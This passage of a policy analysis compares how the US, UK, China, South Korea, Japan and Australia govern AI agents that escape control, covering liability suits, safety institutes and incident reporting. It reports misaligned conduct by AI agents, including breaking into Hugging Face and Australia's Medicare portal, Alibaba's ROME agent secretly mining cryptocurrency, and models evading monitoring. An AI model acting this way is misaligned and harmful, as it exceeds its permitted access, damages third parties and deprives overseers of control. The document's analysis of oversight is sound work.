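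Congress could fill the gap. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have announced an AI Agent Accountability Act, which would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents are responsible for hacking. Ohm has proposed letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) when an agent carries out a cyberattack. Victims can already bring some civil suits under the CFAA, but only over a violation of it, so the problem of intention remains. The CFAA also expressly rules out suits for negligently designed software.

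Ohm would impose strict liability for serious physical injuries and deaths, which means a developer could be held liable without proof that it was careless. The law already treats people who use explosives in roughly this way. Strict liability would spare courts a long argument about what counts as reasonable care in a new field, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, because nobody was physically injured.

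### Evidence, compensation and expertise

Litigation has already produced some public evidence. Without Bonta's investigation, outsiders might not know that OpenAI had counted more than 80 losses of control. If the case proceeds, his lawyers can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. OpenAI can dispute the evidence in front of an independent judge, an opportunity Anthropic did not have before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5.

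Compensation is uncertain. The restitution California seeks would return money that OpenAI obtained improperly, so it would go mainly to people who had paid OpenAI. Hugging Face could sue for negligence to recover its clean-up costs, but California courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, since the leak had not damaged their property. Hugging Face would have to persuade a court that an intrusion into its servers was different.

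These laws can sometimes apply before anyone is injured. The FTC can act on likely harm, and a nuisance order is meant to remove a continuing danger. In practice, officials usually learn of the danger from an accident, and the cases are so slow that a frontier model may be obsolete before the first hearing. The lead-paint litigation, for example, began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019.

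The lawsuits may also discourage candour. Bonta uses OpenAI's years of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks to argue that it should have foreseen this one, and the nonprofits use executives' warnings in much the same way. This is ordinary legal practice, but it gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague warnings and short incident reports. A duty to report incidents would help because the company could no longer stay quiet.

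Judges and consumer-protection lawyers also lack the NSA's knowledge of hacking. They can hear expert witnesses, and METR's investigators would be good ones, but a state court can't readily consult a classified test. These limits matter most when a court has to say what a company must do. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to maintain a reasonable data-security programme, because the order did not specify what the company had to change. An order against OpenAI would need to describe a safe test environment precisely enough for a judge to tell whether the company had built one. That would be difficult, since the company's own engineers mistakenly thought they had built one in July.

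## What the safety institutes are allowed to do

Several governments have safety institutes that test advanced models. These institutes employ people who build test environments and try to break them, and a judge who had to describe a safe environment would want their advice. The British and American institutes can't order a developer to do anything, but companies have let them examine models before release, sometimes with the safeguards switched off. As a result, the institutes' staff probably know more about these systems than almost anyone else outside the companies.

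### The UK institute

The British government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during an international summit at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of a task force with £100 million in initial funding. The founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it three jobs: testing advanced models, doing basic safety research and sharing information. The tests were to cover dangerous capabilities (such as hacking), effects on society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. The last category included a model's ability to deceive its operators and to replicate on its own.

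Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It gained a team on criminal misuse, which it runs jointly with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Kyle also said the institute's work would not change, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the announcement.

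The institute is legally part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statute of its own and isn't a regulator, so a minister could change its remit without a vote in Parliament, as Kyle did. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, puts the American centre's $10 million budget at about an eighth of the British institute's, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year.

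The institute gets access to unreleased models only when companies allow it. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not yet given it a model to test before release, although they had agreed to do so in principle at Bletchley. Access has improved a lot since then, partly because the institute offers companies skilled testing for free, but developers still decide which models to hand over and when.

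A tester that relies on AI companies' goodwill has some reason to avoid embarrassing them. There is no public sign that the institute has softened a result, though outsiders would find it hard to tell.

### The US centre and its three names

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction and placed it inside NIST, the standards agency. Its original job was to help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to study emerging risks and known harms.

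In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The mandate he gave CAISI was largely about national security. The centre was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten the country, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

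The institute got its third name in the autumn of 2026, when CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. President Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is the 2025 text with "SI" in place of "AI".

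The centre has two duties with no British counterpart. It is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, and it represents the United States abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". It could therefore find a serious fault in an American model while urging foreign governments to leave American models alone. A March 2026 slide deck by NIST (2026) lists five areas of focus for the centre: adoption of AI at home, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Misaligned conduct isn't on the list, though it could come under secure deployment.

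The centre's $10 million is small by NIST's own estimate of what AI work requires. In March 2024 NIST asked Congress for an additional $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, though that request covered more than the centre, according to Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025). Tests can be cheap to run, as the UK institute's $168 hacking runs suggest, but the people who can design good ones could earn far more at the companies they examine.

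The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days in April 2026. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick in August that many people blamed Burns's departure on the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since been acting director, and the centre still had no permanent leader in early November.

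Like the UK institute, the centre has no statutory basis. A House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte on 25 June that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would do something similar. Until one of these bills passes, a commerce secretary can change the centre's mandate unilaterally.

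### What each may test, and what it can do with the result

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Test hacking ability | Yes | Yes, named in its mandate |
| Test autonomous replication | Yes, named in its founding paper | Not named, but not forbidden |
| Test for deception | Yes, named in its founding paper | Covert behaviour named only for adversaries' systems |
| Compel a developer to give access | No | No |
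| Publish results | Yes, and it often does | Yes, but officials reportedly paused its reports in June 2026 |
| Stop a release | No | No |

The US entries on replication and deception depend on how one reads "demonstrable risks, such as". "Such as" introduces examples, so the centre could probably study a model that copies itself. In 2025, sceptics might have argued that the word "demonstrable" excluded this work, because they regarded loss of control as speculation. That argument is much weaker after the Hugging Face break-in.

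The centre's mandate mentions covert behaviour only once, in a reference to "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in the models of adversaries such as China. It covers American models that hide something only by implication. The centre has nevertheless looked at a related problem in models generally, and its research blog has an entry on cheating in tests of AI agents.

CAISI has no power to demand access to models, but developers give it access. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, building on earlier partnerships. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing in classified facilities, and evaluators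 from other parts of government can take part.

The centre, which had to assess the risk from Fable 5, belongs to the same department as the export-control bureau. A company that volunteers a model without its safeguards is therefore showing it to a department that can restrict it. This gives the centre more influence than its mandate suggests, but it could also make companies less willing to share the models that most need testing. A published rule on when the bureau may use the centre's findings would help.

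The centre's evaluations could also affect what the government buys. The centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support evaluations when agencies acquire AI. But the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of public records up to late August, found nothing to show how agencies use the centre's results in procurement or other decisions.

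### Did renaming change the work?

The British institute's record suggests that a change of name can matter less than it seems. In May 2024, under its old name, the institute published tests of five unnamed models. The tests covered chemistry, biology, hacking, work as agents and resistance to jailbreaks. After the change it kept testing in most of these areas and became more open, naming the models by 2026.

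It also continued to study loss of control. In April 2025, two months after Kyle's announcement, it released RepliBench, a set of tests that covers each step of autonomous replication separately. The best models of the time could do many of the steps but struggled to pass identity checks at cloud companies and to set up copies that would last. Although bias clearly lost its place in the institute's work, some of the research on society survived. In 2025 the institute helped run experiments on how well chatbots change people's political opinions, with almost 77,000 participants.

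The change is easier to see in the United States, though the new name may not have caused it. Before the American institute was renamed, it and the British institute jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024 and published reports on both. The tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. On NIST's list of the centre's news since June 2025, the evaluations devoted to a named model are of Chinese models: several from DeepSeek, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

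The testing methods have stayed fairly consistent. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as roughly equal to GPT-5.2 in overall ability and to Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking, though those models were six and four months older, respectively. The four-month gap in hacking fits the UK institute's estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. In the centre's tests, GLM-5.2 also resisted jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

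The centre can still do the kind of work it did in 2024, and the 40 evaluations show that it does a lot of it. The public mostly sees the work on China. The rest doesn't help customers choose between two American models or researchers check the centre's methods on the most capable systems.

Politics has also affected what the centre publishes about China. In July 2025 the administration told it to evaluate Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. Its first DeepSeek report found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading party narratives about four times as often as American models. Khanna cites reports that the centre has since stopped publishing such results. The British institute publicly announced that it was dropping free speech as a subject, whereas the American centre has apparently dropped one part of it without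 saying why.

Its output in the autumn of 2026 has moved towards guidance. In October it joined the NSA and CISA in publishing the voluntary practices for rogue agents. On 24 November it released a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February. "Uplift" means how much better people perform a task with a model than without one. For a model that explains how to grow a pathogen, an uplift study compares how far novices get with the model and with a search engine. This is a better measure of danger than the model's score on a biology exam, and an agency could use it under either kind of law.

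### The halt to publishing

One week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the instruction as a pause while the government put the order into effect. The timing makes some sense because the order had just assigned the NSA a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and a civilian office publishing scores for the same models could have revealed what the NSA was keeping secret.

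Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter on 26 June (Office of Sen. Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and that businesses need warnings about security flaws in Chinese models.

The centre has continued to publish some of its research, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it had stopped. It released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, five weeks after the reported instruction. Later that month it released a joint assessment with the UK institute, which found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop the model from attempting offensive hacking. NIST's list also has an entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in mid-August. The pause may have applied only to American models, or officials may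 have relaxed it after complaints such as Budd's. The administration hasn't explained, and nobody outside can tell which results it is holding back.

Senators were also unsure who was in charge. In August, two months after an executive order on the subject, the Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked the administration to identify the officials who evaluate models and decide on their release, and to explain the roles of CAISI, the NSA and several other bodies.

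### Reporting to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that political staff could alter the centre's findings or tone them down to please technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to carry out policy on such powerful systems. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, had argued more broadly in June that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermines trust in its oversight of AI (*Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy*, 2026).

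Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money, since a small office inside a standards agency is easy to ignore. OpenAI, among others, has asked policymakers to give the centre more of both. The Wilson Center's findings lend some support to the argument for prominence, because if no one can show that agencies use the centre's results, a direct route to decision-makers might be useful. Money is less certain, since Congress controls the budget and the White House can only request funding.

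The critics have the better evidence so far. Burns's removal and the publishing pause suggest that political officials were willing to intervene before the new arrangement, though nobody has shown that they changed a finding. The bigger problem is that the arrangement is informal. The British institute also answers to politicians, but through a named minister whom Parliament can question. If someone in the White House asked the American centre to soften a report, there might be no record of who had asked. A formal reporting line and a rule that the centre publishes its methods and a summary of each result would keep most of the new arrangement's advantages.

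### Japan's institute and the international network

Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, has a remit that isn't labelled as security. It sits within an agency that promotes information technology, and much of its work is writing guides that companies can use to test their own systems. Its evaluation guide covers fairness and privacy as well as security. The British institute gives officials the results of its tests and has published much more than the Japanese institute about what the most capable models can do.

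The institutes cooperate through a network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024, hosted by the Commerce and State Departments. It was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has since dropped "safety" from its name too, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members run joint tests and publish advice on methods, but no member can bind another.

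Shared testing methods are useful mainly because, if two institutes give a model different amounts of time or different tools, their governments may disagree about whether it is dangerous without realising why. Methods are also easier to agree on than policy. The European AI Office can fine companies, and the American centre's mandate includes resisting foreign regulation, but the two can still agree on how to count a successful hack.

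### What Senators Cantwell and Rounds asked for

On 13 October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to the White House about escaping AI agents. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and Rounds, a Republican, chairs the Senate's military subcommittee on cybersecurity. They addressed the letter to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A week earlier, Cantwell had published principles for regulating AI that included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

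The senators wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped, evaded monitoring or done other unexpected things. Many of these incidents are probably trivial, because "unexpected" is a broad category, but the senators' main requests don't depend on the total.

The senators want the centre to have the budget and expertise to develop measurable standards for safety and security. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that these standards would cover the environments in which companies train models, test them and use them internally, including protection against agents that escape. This would fill the most obvious gap in the centre's mandate and deal with internal testing, which the review under Executive Order 14409 leaves out.

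Johnson's article presents the letter as a call to mandate standards. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, NIST and its centre "must accelerate the development of standards", which puts the obligation on the government. The difference matters because NIST isn't a regulator, and its standards bind a company only if Congress, a regulator or a contract requires compliance.

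The senators' other main request is independent testing. They want the centre, the Energy Department and its national laboratories to be able to test models for hacking ability, help with biological and chemical weapons, escape from test environments and other rule-breaking. They also want universities and qualified private evaluators to take part. The laboratories are a sensible choice, since they already handle secret work on nuclear weapons and have large computers.

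Most outside testing is currently by invitation, including METR's investigation at OpenAI. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing in September that OpenAI tightly controls who can examine its unreleased models. Nondisclosure agreements limit what the investigators may discuss. Painter also warned that companies now rely largely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. More laboratories and better-paid staff would improve the tests, but developers could still turn testers away unless Congress also makes access compulsory.

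## China, Britain, South Korea, Japan and Australia

American and British testers see an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. In China, a company can't offer a chatbot to the public until officials have tested it. In one procedure, they check whether the model encourages people to overthrow the government, discriminates, or gives away trade secrets.

### China's single regulator

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which runs this procedure, also censors the internet, enforces personal data law and supervises network security. It is also a Communist Party body, because the same staff serve as the office of the party's cyberspace commission. The police and the Ministry of State Security have their own powers, but an AI company deals mainly with the CAC.

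Xi Jinping introduced the doctrine behind this arrangement, "comprehensive national security", in 2014. It originally covered eleven fields, including the armed forces, culture, the economy and the environment, and officials have since added AI. Political security, meaning the party's hold on power, comes first. The National Security Law of 2015 defines national security broadly enough to include people's welfare and economic development. A chatbot that cheats its customers and one that criticises the party could both fall under that definition, though the party would care much more about the second. Chinese officials therefore rarely have to decide whether a failure is a market matter or a security matter before they act.

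The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in 2023. Any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing, and in practice this includes every general-purpose chatbot. The process goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer tests the model against a national standard, or hires someone to do it.
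2. The developer sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords.
3. The provincial office runs its own tests and passes the file to Beijing.
4. The CAC decides whether to accept the filing, and publishes the names of the services it accepts.

The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, and the total passed 700 by the end of 2025.

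The standard lists 31 risks. Eight of them concern "core socialist values", and the others include discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of privacy. A developer needs at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of acceptable ones, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything.

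This mostly tests what a model will say. An early version of the standard, from 2024, told developers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but set no test for any of these. A model that was excellent at hacking could probably pass if it gave acceptable answers.

The Interim Measures also exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public, a gap much like the one in the EU's AI Act. At least one Chinese case falls into it. At the end of 2025, an Alibaba research team published a paper on an agent called ROME. During training, the agent had opened a hidden connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside computer and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had asked it to do either. The team found out because the cloud's firewall raised alerts.

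Other Chinese law might apply to a more damaging escape. Since November 2025, companies that run networks have had to report significant cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours. One threshold is a direct loss of 5 million yuan (about $700,000), far below the $1 billion in California's SB 53. But the duty falls on whoever runs the affected network. If one company's agent broke into another company's servers, the victim would clearly have to report it, but the developer might not.

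China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. Its new article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring, but gives developers no specific duties. The higher fines matter more to companies. They now reach 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the worst cases, whether a security failure that cripples critical infrastructure or a failure to block banned content. The law also lets the authorities freeze the assets of foreign organisations that seriously damage China's network security. This power might apply to an American company whose agent broke into a Chinese ministry.

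China's most direct official discussion of loss of control is in *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, guidance that a national standards committee released in September 2025 under the CAC's direction. It warns that AI might in future acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself and compete with people for control. The second version made preventing loss of control a guiding principle, and it recommends that people keep the final decision and be able to shut a system down in an emergency. China requires companies to control the content their models produce, but following this guidance on loss of control is so far voluntary. The CAC could turn parts of it into binding rules fairly quickly, as it has done with earlier standards on content.

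### Britain: a compact before a statute

Britain has no AI statute. Under a 2023 policy, existing regulators apply their own laws to AI, so the medicines regulator handles medical software and the data regulator handles privacy. The Labour government promised in 2024 to put requirements on companies developing the most powerful models, but it never introduced a bill. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026.

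On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave a different answer to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the other House of Commons committees. He wants an international agreement on principles, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he put this agreement ahead of a British bill.

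The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for the compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and developers keep it away from bad actors.

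On paper, the compact would do better than most existing law at covering a model that escapes or deceives. Its first principle applies even if nobody has been hurt. The principle also depends on detecting deception, because people can't step in if a model has hidden what it is doing. According to the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham told the committee that the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs".

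Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, whose staff believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. A more immediate reason, he told the committee, was that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. One recent attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though the investigation was still going on.

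Criminals using AI to attack a benefits office pose a different problem from an AI agent that escapes its developer's control. The British government already has security agencies to deal with such criminal misuse. It also intends to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would extend the rules to data centres. This would help with attacks of any origin. But like China's reporting rule, the bill mainly places duties on organisations that might be attacked. It would not require a developer to report an attack on a hospital merely because it had built the escaped agent responsible.

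Britain may not have to finish the compact before it writes a statute. A G20 agreement would include both the United States and China, where nearly all frontier developers are. But G20 declarations require every member's consent and aren't legally binding, so each country would still need its own law to make a company comply. A short British act requiring developers to report escapes would not stop Burnham from negotiating, and might give other governments something to copy.

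Liam Byrne, a Labour MP whose committee had published its own report on AI safety two weeks earlier, asked Burnham whether the companies would really accept his principles. He told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, had told him that governments needed to intervene. Even if that is so, a company can support rules in general and still object to publishing specific information.

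### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's Act, it regulates companies and leaves out AI that the state uses solely for defence or national security. The science ministry enforces it.

The Act's safety duty applies to models whose training compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations, a threshold the government set by decree. The developer of such a model must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the ministry the results. This duty is broad enough to include escape and deception, although the Act doesn't name either, and "throughout the model's life" suggests that it could apply before release. Unlike California and New York law, the Act doesn't require the developer to report each incident by a deadline.

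The duty may have applied to almost no companies so far. The decree adds conditions, including that the model use the most advanced technology, and when the Act took effect, the ministry indicated that no existing model met them all. Based on Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 would probably fall below the threshold too. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and a company would generally face it only after ignoring an order to correct a violation. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

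A $20,000 fine won't deter OpenAI, but the ministry's power to order a company to stop a violation could matter more. The Act also covers foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users, and the largest of them must appoint a representative in South Korea. If the government lowered the threshold, it would have a reasonable basis for questioning a foreign developer about a model's escape.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 contains no fines. Companies must try to use AI responsibly and cooperate with the government's measures. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, then give companies advice or guidance. Japanese companies often follow official guidance even without a legal penalty, partly because they deal with the same ministries for years and don't want a public reprimand. Guidance works less well with an American developer that has a sales office in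 Tokyo but runs its test agents in California.

If an AI agent attacked Japan's power grid, officials would probably turn to a different law. The Active Cyber Defence legislation, also passed in 2025, allows the police and the armed forces to disable servers used in serious cyberattacks, including servers abroad. It is a security measure, and officials might be able to use it without knowing whether a criminal, a foreign army or a misaligned model was behind the attack. It would only stop the attack, however, and the government would still need the company's cooperation to find out why the model did it.

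### Australia: a breach by a foreign company's agent

Australia hosts no frontier developer, but in June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare statistics portal. Such an incident is still mostly hypothetical for the other four governments.

The Australian government classed the breach as both model misconduct and a cyber incident affecting a government system. In September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) began a rapid review, and its *Terms of Reference* describe the event as "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task, resulting in a cyber incident". The reviewers likewise included both the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's counterpart to the NSA, and the Australian AI Safety Institute, which is part of the industry department.

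Information Age reports that OpenAI's email to the public tip inbox was about a "security vulnerability" and used neither description. OpenAI explained in the email that one of its models had got the server to carry out the model's instructions, and offered a briefing. Services Australia treated the email like any other tip and took five days to confirm the flaw. The National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learned of it only after nine days. They were the most likely to see that this was something new, and they might have heard within hours if OpenAI had emailed them or called the event an escape.

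The public learned these details because a senator, Fatima Payman, requested the documents and the minister for government services tabled them in parliament in November. The documents also show that government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to announce it themselves.

Someone has since published the information the agent took, according to The New Indian Express's *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate was still investigating in late September, and Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reported that three other government systems might have been compromised.

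On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would create an AI safety regulator, and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The regulator does not exist yet because parliament must first pass a law. New AI legislation is expected to take effect from 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

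*Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists the six planned standards. Developers would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, identify and reduce major risks, and report cybersecurity incidents to the government. They would also have to allow independent assessment of their models, publish their safety frameworks, and adapt as the rules change. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) adds that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments. The government has not said how large the penalties would be.

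If parliament enacts these standards roughly as announced, they would fit the Medicare case better than any of the laws in California, New York or Brussels. They cover models still in development, so it wouldn't matter that OpenAI had never sold this one. Companies would also have to report incidents that caused no deaths or billion-dollar losses. The New Indian Express reports that the planned duty extends to "misaligned behavior", so it would also cover much of what models do to deceive their developers.

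It would also cover much else, since a model that deletes the wrong file has conflicted with its developer's intentions. The regulator will need to set a minimum severity, or it will have the same problem with trivial reports as the US House draft. The review was more tentative than Albanese. Its third recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", so the drafters still have to choose the deadline and the threshold.

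Even a strict deadline would have had limited effect here. It would have removed most of the month OpenAI took to send its email, but not the nearly eight weeks before that, when neither the company nor the government had noticed anything. The duty to keep security controls on models in development is the one that might have helped, by making OpenAI watch the agent more closely in June.

### Can Australia prosecute a developer?

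Albanese said in September that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could be charged with a crime, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). In November a reporter asked him whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he didn't answer directly. The obstacle to charging OpenAI is probably the same as in the United States, since Australia's main hacking offences also require a person to intend the access and know it is unauthorised.

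The review suggested solving this problem with a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would be guilty if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The prosecutor wouldn't have to identify an employee who intended harm. Australia has used this approach for foreign bribery since 2024. A company there is guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe abroad, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this.

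The model suits misaligned conduct quite well, because it makes the company's precautions the central issue. It would also give developers a reason to document those precautions. It is hard to decide which steps are reasonable, however, when even the best laboratories have had escapes. A jury could fairly easily conclude that a company should have switched on a monitor it already owned, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether the company should have foreseen a kind of behaviour no one had seen before.

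Cybersecurity Minister Tony Burke said the aim was that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The comparison with a gun is a little unfair to a developer whose model behaves well in nearly all of its work, but it fits better when a model has strong hacking skills, internet access and no safeguards.

The government published the review's recommendations but withheld the review itself, and Albanese suggested that this was for national security reasons. Defence Minister Richard Marles said the review made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections". Outsiders can't check that claim, and the government's own experience casts some doubt on it: it did not notice an intruder in June until the intruder's owner wrote to it in September.

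### Institutions, and who hosts the developers

The five countries' choices depended partly on which offices they already had. China's CAC was already examining online services for political content, so it examined AI models for it too. South Korea's science ministry promotes the AI industry as well as regulating it, and the country's Act places light duties on very few companies. Britain has a respected testing institute but no AI regulator, and its prime minister is offering the institute's expertise to other countries. In Australia, the prime minister's department led the review and could bring in the intelligence agency and the safety institute, which may be why its description of the breach covered both the model's conduct and the cyber incident.

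Hosting an AI company matters mainly because it determines what a government can do before something goes wrong. China can stop DeepSeek from launching a chatbot, and its police can enter the company's offices. The United States could interrupt Anthropic's service with a letter. Australia has no such power over OpenAI. Its planned standards would apply to frontier companies "operating in Australia" (Xinhua, *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers*, 2026), so its leverage is access to a market of about 28 million people. An agent from a company with no Australian customers could break into Medicare without the company ever having been subject to the standards. The EU relies on the same leverage, but its market is about sixteen times as large.

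A government without its own frontier developers also has less to lose from strict rules. That would explain why Australia's plans are tougher than the laws in South Korea and Japan, which are both trying to build up national AI companies. But timing is at least as good an explanation. South Korea and Japan passed their laws before any agent had broken into a government's computers, and Australia is writing its law afterwards, as the victim. China also doesn't fit the first explanation, since it hosts many developers and is very strict with them about speech. If South Korea lowers its compute threshold or adds a duty to report escapes in the next year or two, timing will look like the more important factor.

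Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, argues that the regulator will be effective only if Australia becomes part of the frontier AI supply chain, and she wants to "attract training compute to Australia". If companies trained their models in Australian data centres, inspectors could visit them and a court could order them to stop. But the government would also have investments to protect, and the companies could threaten to move them elsewhere.

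## Secrecy, appeal and the courts once a decision is called national security

Prime Minister Albanese suggested that Australia's review was withheld for national security reasons, and the only effect was to keep a document from the public. In American law, calling something a national security matter can also remove the public's chance to comment on a rule, most of a company's right to sue, and the company's right to see the evidence against it.

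### What the label removes in US law

The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a federal agency to publish a draft rule, consider public comments and explain its final choice, but section 553(a)(1) of Title 5 of the U.S. Code exempts any rule that involves "a military or foreign affairs function". The Act also lets people harmed by an agency's decision ask a court to strike it down as unlawful or arbitrary.

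Export controls have a wider exemption. Section 4821 of Title 50 removes them from both parts of the Act, so Commerce has no general duty to consult the public and companies can't bring the ordinary kind of lawsuit. A company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but the second argument rarely succeeds. In 2022 a Chinese textile company, Changji Esquel, made that argument after Commerce blacklisted it over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, required the company to show that Commerce had broken a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and refused to suspend the listing.

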